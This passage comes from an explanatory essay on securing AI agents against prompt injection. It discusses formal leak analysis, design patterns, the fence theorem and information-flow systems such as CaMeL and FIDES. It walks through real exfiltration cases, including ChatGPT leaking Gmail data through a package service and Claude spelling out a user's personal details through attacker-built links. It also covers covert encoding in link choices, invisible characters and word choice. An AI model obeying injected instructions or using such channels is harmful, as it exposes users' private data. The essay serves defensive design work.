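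An attacker could leave a command in such a note and later collect the result in the same way. The victim's session first needed an instruction to look there, which could come from a prompt the victim pasted in or a shared conversation. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved data from the victim's Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) notes that the transfer needed no attacker-controlled server. OpenAI has since shut down the package service involved.

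In both cases OpenAI had blocked the obvious connections and assumed that this isolated the container. Lampson anticipated something close to the second case in 1973, when he required every service that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined itself. Many accounts could reach the package service, and it stored what they wrote. A safer design would let containers download packages but not write to the service, and would keep one account's requests from affecting anything another account could observe.

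Both findings are also evidence against closing channels one at a time as people discover them. A developer who starts with no connections and adds only the necessary ones has fewer to examine. The developer still has to examine each added service, because it may include features the agent doesn't need, such as notes on packages.

### The links that the attacker wrote

Anthropic's rule on web addresses failed because web_fetch accepted links on pages it had already fetched, as well as addresses from the user and from search results. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used such links to extract personal details from Claude, although the model never composed an address. Paul built a website with links for the letters of the alphabet, each leading to another page of links. Claude spelled out private information through the links it followed, and Paul's server recorded the sequence.

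He obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. Claude revealed this data through its choice of which address to visit, because that choice depended on the data. The rule was based on the assumption that an address the model didn't write can't carry the model's data. This is true only of the text of the address, which was the same for every visitor.

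Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It removed the tool's ability to follow links from the pages it fetches, so a user who wants Claude to move on to a linked page may have to supply the address. This closed the channel Paul used, but if an attacker got several pages into the same list of search results, Claude's choice among them could still reveal a little information.

### How much can a choice reveal?

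If an agent can visit any one of *k* permitted addresses and an attacker sees which one it chooses, each choice reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. There are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* choices, so a sequence reveals at most *n* log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits.

A six-digit security code has 1,000,000 possible values, or about 19.9 bits. Each choice among 1,024 links can carry 10 bits, so two visits are enough to send the whole code. This only requires the attacker and the agent to share a numbering that assigns an ordered pair of links to each code.

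With 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet, each choice carries about 4.7 bits, so the same code takes five visits. With only one permitted address, as in Dongol's newsletter example, each decision whether to visit it carries up to one bit.

The table compares these choices with channels where the model writes the text, assuming 2,000 free characters at 6 bits each for a web address and 200 at 5 bits each for a name lookup.

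| What the model controls | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 1,000-byte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a web address | 12,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The text of a name lookup | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |
| A choice among 1,024 links | 10 | 2 | 800 |
| A choice among 26 links | 4.7 | 5 | 1,702 |
| Whether to visit one address | 1 | 20 | 8,000 |

The last row counts opportunities to visit, since a decision not to visit also carries information.

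These are upper limits. The attacker learns less if the model chooses the wrong link or if some of the visits go unseen. But the calculation has to include everything the attacker can observe. If the agent can also visit at any of four distinguishable times, each choice carries 2 more bits, and a company that counts only the links will underestimate the leak.

### What does narrowing a channel achieve?

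A narrow channel protects large amounts of data well. If the assistant could leak only by choosing among 1,024 links, an attacker would need 800,000 visits to obtain an account file of one million bytes. With a limit of 20 visits per day, that would take more than a century, and somebody would probably notice long before then that the assistant was reaching its limit every day.

This guarantee holds however the model behaves, as long as the software enforces the limit and the company has counted every channel. It meets the definition of "secured by design" for preventing more than 200 bits from leaving through these links in one day, but not for preventing all leaks.

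Small secrets get much less protection. The same 20 visits could reveal ten security codes or a 128-bit encryption key, which needs only 13 visits and may unlock far more data than the channel could carry. Check Point notes that instead of taking whole documents, an attacker can use an injected prompt to request the model's conclusions, such as a medical assessment or a summary of a contract. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether the company would accept a higher price from the supplier, takes only one bit.

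A partial leak can be harmful too. An agent that makes three choices among 26 links can't reveal a complete six-digit code, but it can narrow the million possibilities to about 57. An attacker who is allowed three guesses then has roughly a 5% chance of getting the code right, up from 3 in a million.

Limits also need to cover the right period. If a company allows one bit per conversation but an attacker can trigger a new conversation every hour, the attacker can collect a six-digit code in 20 hours. If the code expires after ten minutes, it will be useless by then. Narrow channels therefore protect secrets that change quickly better than facts that stay true, such as a diagnosis.

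The company can remove the email assistant's web access, block external images in its answers, and prevent it from writing to shared storage. The company may lose little, because the assistant needs none of these channels to answer the supplier. The assistant must still be able to send the reply, and an allowlist of addresses cannot protect the data in that reply, because the supplier's address has to be on the list. A free-text reply of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 3,300 bits, enough for more than 160 six-digit codes.

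## What is gained by planning before untrusted content is read?

The company has to let the assistant reply to the supplier, but it can stop the supplier's message from determining how the assistant uses that outbound channel. In the ordinary agent loop, the model chooses each tool call after reading everything that earlier calls returned, so a stranger's email can influence every later choice. A developer can instead have the model choose its calls before it reads anything except the user's request.

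The principle behind such designs, given in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Untrusted content may supply values, such as an invoice number, but it must not choose actions, such as sending an email. This protects the agent's control flow, the order in which its steps run. It doesn't necessarily protect secrets, because a value sent out can contain one.

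The group, whose members work at Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, doubts that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. It therefore describes six patterns for agents with narrower purposes and applies them to ten examples, including an email and calendar assistant.

### Fixing the actions in advance

With the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. The email assistant's actions might be "list this supplier's unpaid invoices" and "send the standard payment notice for this invoice". The supplier's message can't redirect the model, because the model never reads it. The supplier can still influence the data an action handles, for example by putting the wrong amount on an invoice. Ana also has to read the message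 herself and tell the assistant which notice to send, and the developers have to foresee every kind of notice.

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read results but not change its list of calls. For Ana's request, the model might commit to this plan before opening the message:

1. Read this morning's message from the supplier.
2. Read the supplier's record in the account file.
3. Send an email to the supplier's address, with a body to be written later.

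If the message tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a journalist, the software blocks the call because it is not in the plan. The attacker can still influence the body of the reply, so a request for the whole record "for reconciliation" may succeed.

A plan protects more when it fixes more of the arguments to its tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injected instruction can still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, a plan to "read a record, then send an email" would let an attacker choose both the record and the recipient.

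The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which can contain loops and conditions. This helps with a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week", where nobody knows the number of emails in advance. For the supplier, the program could be:

```
message = read_inbox(today, supplier)
record  = read_accounts(supplier)
reply   = model("draft an answer", message, record)
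send_email(supplier, reply)
```

The attacker can't add a line to the program but can influence the value of `reply`, because the model that produces it reads the attacker's text and the private record together. If a condition in the program depends on the message, the attacker can also influence which branch runs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little usefulness by planning first, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can't use the results of one query to determine whether another is needed. Some tasks can't be planned in advance at all.

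### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Map-reduce is a pattern for jobs that involve many separate documents. Suppose Ana asks which of this morning's 30 messages concern unpaid invoices. The software gives each message to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may answer only "yes" or "no". Ordinary code then collects the messages marked "yes". A malicious message can cause the model to misclassify it, but it can't affect how the assistant handles the other 29.

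The protection also depends on whether the final step involves reading the untrusted files. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent finds invoices this way and another model then emails them to the accounts department. If that model only attaches the selected files, a malicious file can have no more effect than a genuine invoice. But if it reads the files to write a summary, hidden instructions reach a model that can send email.

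The more general dual-model pattern comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could, for instance, update his to-do list from a colleague's latest email. The pattern uses two models. The privileged model plans and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them:

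1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's message. The orchestrator stores the text under the name $MESSAGE and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the invoice number in $MESSAGE. The orchestrator stores the answer as $INVOICE.
3. The privileged model requests the record for $INVOICE, and the orchestrator inserts the number into the database call. It stores the result as $RECORD.
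4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from $MESSAGE and $RECORD, then sends the result to the supplier without seeing it.

The attacker can't make the privileged model propose a new call, because that model never sees the attacker's words. But the attacker can influence every value the quarantined model produces. In step 2, the message could supply another company's invoice number, and the assistant would look up the wrong record. In step 4, the quarantined model has both the injected instructions and the private record, so it can copy the record into the reply.

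Dongol proves that this kind of leak is possible with an assistant that keeps private notes. When manipulated, the quarantined model quotes the notes in a reply it would otherwise write from the email alone. Human approval may not prevent the leak, because the model can encode data in invisible characters. Software could remove those characters, but the model could also encode data in its choice of words. Willison later credited CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also checks where each value may go, with addressing a flaw in his pattern.

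### Removing the user's prompt

The patterns described so far still let instructions in the user's own prompt influence the plan. The pasted prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise would have been dangerous under most of them, because the planner would have treated it as the user's request. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, partly addresses this by deleting text from the context once the model no longer needs it.

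Suppose Ana pastes text from a web page into her request, and the text contains an instruction to add customer data to the next email. The software turns her request into tool calls and then deletes the request before the model drafts the reply. The pasted instruction can no longer affect the draft directly, though it may already have influenced the choice of calls. The supplier's message remains in the context and can still influence the draft. Deleting the request also removes any legitimate instructions in it, such as to keep the reply short.

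A hidden instruction can remain after the message containing it is deleted if the model repeats it in something the software keeps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's answer to the patient. Deleting the patient's message isn't enough if the summary contains the instruction. The developer can delete the summary too, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. Alternatively, the developer can replace the summary with a form that has no free text, if such a form can describe the symptoms adequately.

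### Meta's Rule of Two

Other designs remove a capability from the agent instead of restricting its plan. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. It allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

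An agent that needs all three properties must not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. The three ways to comply have different consequences for the task of answering the supplier:

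| Properties the agent keeps | Restriction on Email-Bot | Consequence for answering the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs and private data | It emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The supplier must be a trusted recipient, so only a check of the draft would protect the record |
| Untrustworthy inputs and external communication | It has no sensitive data | It can't look up the invoice |
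| Private data and external communication | It reads only messages from trustworthy senders | It can answer if the supplier counts as trustworthy, but someone who breaks into the supplier's mailbox can attack it |

The first restriction would stop a stranger who wants Email-Bot to forward the inbox to a new address. It is much weaker when the attacker is also the intended recipient.

An agent may switch between permitted combinations during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the agent may still have hostile instructions from the internet in its context. Under this arrangement, Ana's assistant could research the supplier online and then read the account file, but after that it could only show her the answer.

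Willison (2025) reviewed the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, two days after Meta's post. In an addition, also posted as simonw (2025), he objected to Meta's diagram because it marked combining untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do harm, for example by sending fraudulent emails from a company's address. The rule is easier to defend as a minimum requirement. Meta presents it as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that it doesn't prevent false answers or protect a user who approves requests blindly.

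### Dropping to the author's privileges

Under the rule that David C passed on, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the content it reads. This can be more precise than removing a whole capability. If *P*(*x*) is the set of actions that party *x* may take, an assistant that works for Ana and has read text from parties *a* and *b* may take only the actions in *P*(Ana) ∩ *P*(*a*) ∩ *P*(*b*).

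That set may be empty for a stranger's email, but it needn't be for the supplier's. Many companies let suppliers check the status of their own invoices, and an assistant with only the supplier's privileges could look up that status and report it. The supplier would learn only what it was already entitled to know, because the assistant would have no access to the internal notes or other customers' records.

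The rule is hard to apply when the software doesn't know who wrote the text. A sender's address can be faked, and a trustworthy message may quote an untrustworthy one. A single advertisement in the same context could leave the assistant with almost no privileges, so each message would need a separate session. The news site The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

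Once the model has read the account file, withdrawing access to the file does not protect its contents unless the software also withdraws every tool that could send them out.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol formally studies agents in which a trusted planner fixes the plan before the first untrusted read and a trusted monitor checks every tool call and every read.

Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content, as in his approval examples. He uses this comparison because any assistant whose job includes disclosing private data fails the more obvious requirement of noninterference, which is that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs.

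For each complete run of an agent, let Sec be the sequence of secrets it reads, Act the attacker's inputs, and Obs what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) if

Sec(run 1) = σ<sub>1</sub>, Sec(run 2) = σ<sub>2</sub>, Act(run 1) = Act(run 2), and Obs(run 1) ≠ Obs(run 2).

An agent leaks a pair of secrets if an attacker can do the same thing twice, once with each secret, and tell from the results which one the agent held. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting with the same memory and trusted inputs, leaks every pair that the real agent leaks. The attacker may use a different email against the reference agent.

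Suppose an assistant's plan is to send Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and it obeys an injected email that just tells it to send the calendar. The assistant is still relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the calendar too. If the assistant instead obeys an injected email asking for a password-reset code, it is not relatively secure, because the plan never involves sending the code and no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

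The definition lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them. An injected call's arguments may depend on everything in the agent's memory. Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, can't help by itself, because the attacker can choose a model that responds to marked text as another model would to unmarked text.

Relative security can still be too lenient. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker make one guess at a secret and replies only whether the guess was right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. An attacker can tell any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent, so the real agent passes even though it reveals far more in a single run. Dongol defines a stricter version that prevents this by requiring the attacker's input to the reference agent to be computed from the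 input to the real agent alone, without knowledge of the secret. The fence theorem also holds for this version.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Let *C* be the set of tools the agent may use and *R* the set the fence withdraws. The monitor allows a call only if its tool is in *C*. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor removes the tools in *R* from *C*, leaving *C* \ *R*.

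The theorem states that every plan is relatively secure under such a fence, given these conditions:

- Each injected instruction causes a single call, to a tool in *R*.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may obey at the fifth step, for instance, but it can't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.
- Nothing returns the tools in *R* to the agent.
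- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see when the monitor refuses a call.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the real model has no injected instructions, so both agents do the same things. Afterwards, the monitor refuses every injected call, and the refusal changes neither the agent's memory nor anything the attacker sees. The reference agent waits during these calls. When the real agent takes the next step of its plan, the reference agent takes the same step and the monitor makes the same decision. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, inputs and messages.

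The match doesn't include timing, so an attacker who can measure delays might learn something from the time the agent spends on refused calls. The second condition is also restrictive, since a model's decision to obey could easily depend on private data in its context. The fence would still refuse that model's calls, but the theorem doesn't cover what else the model's behaviour might reveal. The theorem also doesn't cover tools whose answers depend on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

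### Why the fence must come first

In another set of examples, the plan itself contains a step that locks the sending tool. Dongol compares three positions for this step:

| Design | First step | Second step | Third step | What an injected email can send out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email | Read the secret | Lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email | Lock | Read the secret | Private data already in memory |
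| Early fence | Lock | Read the email | Read the secret | Nothing |

With the late fence, the model can follow the email's instructions after the agent has read the secret but before the lock. The middle fence protects that secret, because the agent reads it only after the lock. But the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data out in the short interval between reading the email and the lock. The early fence leaves no such interval. Dongol proves that the early fence is secure against every choice of instructions and schedule, provided that each injection is a single call.

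The idea of relative security comes from research on processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early, which can expose secrets. In that setting, a barrier just before the instruction that leaks can be enough. An injected email adds its own leaking call, which can come at any point after the agent reads the email, so the barrier has to take effect no later than that read.

The same danger returns in an assistant that handles a series of requests. If each new request restores the sending tool while a hostile email from an earlier request is still in the context, the model can obey that email. Starting a fresh session before restoring the tool prevents this, but only if no untrusted content carries over. Dongol models a published attack in which a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and later conversations loaded that instruction. The design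 wrongly treated the memory as trusted. The guarantee is restored if loading the memory counts as an untrusted read and triggers the fence.

### What the 25 examples cover

Dongol examined 25 small agents. His results table lists ten as secure, nine as leaking, and six whose security depends on further conditions, such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. For eight of the ten secure agents, the listed result covers only the attack modelled, though versions of the fence theorem extend the result to a wider class of attacks for two of those eight. The examples isolate individual design choices and aren't a sample of products, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how many real agents leak.

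Dongol proved all the results in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL with the help of Claude Code, and Isabelle checked every step. He also compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle counterpart. This leaves little room for a mistake in the reasoning, but a company would still have to show that its own software satisfies the assumptions.

The restriction to single calls matters because an injected instruction can leak data without making a call. In one example, the fence withdraws the web tool but leaves the email tool, which the plan needs to return the attacker's own text. The injected instruction overwrites that text with a secret, and the plan then sends the secret. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for injected instructions that run as whole programs, but only if the software discards everything those programs write to memory and the monitor blocks their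 reads as well as their calls.

The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, as in the ordinary agent loop. These agents have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The company would have to rebuild its email assistant around a plan before any of these theorems applied.

### Replying after reading

Suppose the company rebuilds the assistant so that a monitor controls access to SendEmail. When the assistant opens the supplier's message, the monitor withdraws SendEmail. The assistant then reads the invoice record and drafts an answer, but the monitor blocks it from being sent.

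Relative security doesn't detect this failure, because the reference agent is under the same monitor and can't send its reply either. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still complete its task. He finds a similar trade-off in his model of an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, the software-hosting service. An issue posted by a stranger made the agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). A fence on pull requests stops the attack but also stops the agent from proposing a legitimate fix for the issue.

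The assistant would satisfy the theorem if it sent its reply before reading the message. It could acknowledge the message and promise an answer within two days, but it couldn't answer the question. The company could also leave the assistant a tool that sends email only to the supplier. The fence would then stop injected calls that send data to anyone else, but the theorem wouldn't cover injected instructions to send data to the supplier.

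A more useful design keeps the supplier's message away from the model that writes the reply. A quarantined model reads the message and fills in a form with the invoice and the type of question. Ordinary code checks that the invoice is one of the supplier's 20 open invoices and that the question is one of five permitted types. A second model then writes the reply from the completed form and the invoice record.

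The supplier can now choose among only 100 possible forms. Dongol proves that relative security holds for every plan and every monitor if nothing that reaches the model can act as an instruction. A form like this is one way to meet that condition, provided no permitted entry works as an instruction. The record must also exclude free text from the supplier, such as an invoice description, because the second model would read that too.

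The second model could still disclose an internal note by mistake. The assistant could tell the supplier that an invoice will be paid on Friday, but it couldn't respond to a request to pay in two instalments unless someone had put that question on the form.

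## Can labels on data stop a leak?

A form with 100 possible entries protects the account file because the supplier's message has almost no influence over the reply. Information-flow control instead lets the assistant write freely but restricts who may receive the result. The software labels data, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before data reaches a destination. The check therefore depends on where an email's text came from. CheckAccess and Progent do not use this information.

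### Labels and how they combine

A useful label covers two things: who may read a piece of data, and whether an outsider could have written or altered it. The company might label three items like this:

- Anyone may read Ana's request, and it is trusted.
- Only Ana and the supplier may read the supplier's message, and it is untrusted.
- Only Ana and Ben may read the supplier's record in the account file, and it is trusted.

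When the software combines data, it also has to combine the labels. A text that draws on both the message and the record is safe to show only to people who may read both, which here means Ana alone. The text is also untrusted, because an outsider could have influenced part of it. If *S* is a set of permitted readers and *i* is "trusted" or "untrusted", the rule is

(*S*<sub>1</sub>, *i*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*S*<sub>2</sub>, *i*<sub>2</sub>) = (*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>, *i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub>),

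where *i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub> is "trusted" only if both parts are. The operation ⊔ is called the join. It gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of the originals.

Denning (1976) generalized this idea in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice is an ordering in which any two elements have a join (least upper bound) and a meet (greatest lower bound). The notation ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊑ ℓ<sub>2</sub> means that data may flow from label ℓ<sub>1</sub> to label ℓ<sub>2</sub>, because ℓ<sub>2</sub> is at least as restrictive. Some pairs of labels are unordered. For example, Ana and the supplier can read the message, while Ana and Ben can read the record, so neither label is at least as restrictive as the other.

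The software also needs a rule for each destination. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two for agents:

- Confidentiality: the agent may send data with permitted readers *S* to a channel with readers *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*. For an email, *R* is the set of recipients.
- Integrity: the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are all trusted.

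Both rules are older than agents. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed a confidentiality model in which a program may not read data above its own security level or write data to a lower one. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu (1993) treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for such models. The ban on writing to a lower level stops a Trojan horse such as Ana's invoice tool, which can read the account file but can't then write anywhere outsiders can read.

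Kenneth Biba reversed the two rules to protect integrity. In his strict version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. A program that issues payments therefore could not take its instructions from a stranger's email.

### Noninterference

Suppose two versions of the account file differ only in the internal notes, which the supplier may not read. If the assistant satisfies noninterference, the supplier sees the same thing whichever version is real, so it can learn nothing about the notes.

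Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the property in 1982. To state it, let *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> mean that two states of the company's data agree on everything the observer may read, and let *O*(*d*) be what the observer sees when the system runs on *d*. The system is noninterfering if

*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> implies *O*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) = *O*(*d*<sub>2</sub>).

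If the system makes random choices, the comparison can use the same choices for both runs.

Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how to establish this kind of property by analysing a program before it runs, and offered the method as an answer to Lampson's confinement problem. The analysis has to cover two kinds of flow:

- In an explicit flow, data goes directly into a result. If a program computes *y* = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>), then *y* needs a label at least as restrictive as the join of all the inputs' labels.
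- In an implicit flow, data affects which step runs. If a program sets *y* to 1 only when a secret price limit exceeds £10,000, then anyone who reads *y* learns something about the limit, although the program never copied it. So *y* needs the label of the price limit too.

### Why the model's output inherits every label

Nobody can analyse a language model's weights in this way, but the rule for explicit flows doesn't require it, because the rule is the same for every function *f*. The software can therefore treat the model as an unknown function of everything in its context and give the output the join of the labels on all those inputs.

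The guarantee then doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, because the software computes the label from what went into the model and stores it where the model can't change it. If the account file is in the context, the reply gets the same label even if a manipulated model disguises the account numbers.

This reasoning holds only if the software labels everything the model can draw on. Private data can reach the output without a label if the assistant loads unlabelled notes from an earlier session, or if the developer has trained the model on the company's files.

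The rule is also very cautious, since a reply that reads only "Thank you, we are looking into it" gets the same label as one that contains the whole file. Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious approach, in which software finds the part of the context that influenced an answer and has the model answer again from that part alone. The second answer needs only the labels on that part.

### One labelled run

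Here is a run of the ordinary agent loop on Ana's request, with labels added. Each tool result gets the join of its stored label and the label of the call that fetched it, because the choice of what to fetch may depend on earlier data. The context's label is the join of all labels so far, which in this run always equals the label of the latest item.

| Event | Permitted readers | Trusted? | Decision |
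|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request arrives | Anyone | Yes | |
| The model proposes reading the inbox | Anyone | Yes | Allow |
| The supplier's message enters the context | Ana, supplier | No | |
| The model proposes reading the supplier's record | Ana, supplier | No | Allow, since reading sends nothing out |
| The record enters the context | Ana | No | |
| The model proposes an email to the supplier | Ana | No | Block |

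The email breaks both rules. The supplier isn't among its permitted readers, and the model proposed sending it after reading untrusted text. This checker stops the leak, unlike the one that approved all three calls when the supplier asked for the file "for reconciliation".

The supplier also receives nothing if the request was legitimate. The run satisfies noninterference because the supplier receives nothing regardless of what the notes contain.

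More precise labels solve part of this problem. The company could store each invoice's payment status separately from the internal notes and add the supplier as a permitted reader of the status. If the assistant reads only the status, its reply has two permitted readers, Ana and the supplier, and satisfies the confidentiality rule. The reply still breaks the integrity rule, because the supplier's text was in the context when the model decided to send an email. To satisfy both rules, the company has to keep that text away from the model that chooses the calls, as the dual-model pattern does.

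### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines the dual-model pattern with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describe how it works:

1. The planner, which is the pattern's privileged model, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
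2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls itself.
3. The interpreter attaches two tags to every value. "Sources" shows where the value came from, and "readers" shows who may read it. The readers of a calendar event, for example, may be the user and the people invited.
4. When the program has to interpret a message, it calls the quarantined model. The interpreter carries the message's tags over to the answer.
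5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

The four-line program reads the supplier's message and record, has a quarantined model draft a reply, and emails it. The reply draws on both, so only Ana may read it, and the email tool's policy can block the email. If the planner fetches the invoice status instead of the record, the supplier may read the reply. The planner decided to send an email and chose its recipient before the program read the message, so both choices are trusted even though the reply's text isn't. The policy can therefore let the supplier's message influence the text without letting it affect where the reply goes.

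The assistant can now discuss paying in two instalments even though nobody put that question on a form. It can't reveal the internal notes in its reply because the quarantined model never received them.

The tags also limit the harm when the quarantined model returns a false value. In an example that Willison recounts from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and an attacker can alter the meeting notes that contain Bob's address. The address the program gets is still tagged as coming from an untrusted source, so the policy can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

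The outcome depends on the policy as well as the tags. In a similar example from Willison, a reminder about a meeting, the policy requires a trusted recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for describing agents, has a version of CaMeL's email example where the policy instead requires a trusted subject and body. The message is sent even though the recipient's address came from an untrusted email. That policy would presumably allow a false address too, although the attacker would receive only text that contained nothing from an untrusted source.

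According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL and similar systems trust the user, the planner's model and the code of the tools. CaMeL also depends on its interpreter, its policies and the tags that tools give their data. The confidentiality rule needs less trust in the planner than the integrity rule does. If the planner wrote a program that emailed the internal notes to the supplier, a policy that checks who may read the notes would still block the email. But if the planner wrote the wrong payee into the program, the name would count as trusted, and the payment could go ahead.

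Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper, which acknowledges this burden and the risk of approval fatigue when users are asked to approve exceptions. He also points out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it could run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner would then never receive the user's emails.

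Google DeepMind's own paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the 97 user tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it completed 49 (51%). In at least 22 tasks, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planner to reduce these failures. In at least 17 other tasks, the policies blocked a legitimate task, which a stronger planner might not fix.

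Their own system, CaMeLoT, does some of the checking before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker checks every path through those states for rule violations. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and can try again before any tool has acted. CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies on trusted sources in advance. It leaves rules about who may read data to CaMeL, because they can depend on information the agent hasn't fetched yet, such as who was invited to a meeting.

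### FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before it sees any data. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner can choose each tool call after seeing earlier results. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would make the context's label more restrictive.

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the planner's context. If the part's label is no more restrictive, FIDES adds the part to the context. Otherwise, it stores the part in a variable and adds only the variable's name. For instance, the context may include the date and amount of a bank transaction but not the description that the payer wrote. The context's label doesn't change, so the planner can still make consequential calls.

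The planner can use a variable in three ways:

- It can pass the name to a tool. FIDES inserts the contents just before the call and checks their label separately from the label of the call. A trusted decision to send an email can therefore include an untrusted body.
- It can have an isolated model, like CaMeL's quarantined one, answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, with the join of the labels of the context and of everything the isolated model read.
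- It can inspect the contents, which then enter the context and make its label more restrictive.

For Ana's request, FIDES hides the body of the supplier's message from the planner. The planner fetches the invoice status, which it is allowed to see. It then has the isolated model draft a reply from the message and the status, and passes the draft's name to the email tool. The call and the recipient are trusted, and the supplier is one of the draft's permitted readers.

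Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants a calendar event created if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner has the isolated model check for such a request and restricts its answer to "true" or "false". The software enforces this restriction during generation, so the answer cannot contain an instruction. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label. As a deliberate exception to the integrity rule, a policy can then allow a consequential call based on a single untrusted bit while rejecting one based on untrusted free text.

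Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to provide explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. A sequence of steps by the agent satisfies explicit secrecy if it puts nothing secret where the observer can read it. Formally, let *g* be the function that describes the sequence's combined effect on the stored data, and write *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> when two states of that data look the same to the observer. The requirement is that *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> implies *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>). Noninterference also covers what the observer could learn from which steps the agent took. Costa and colleagues consider it too strict for practical use because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

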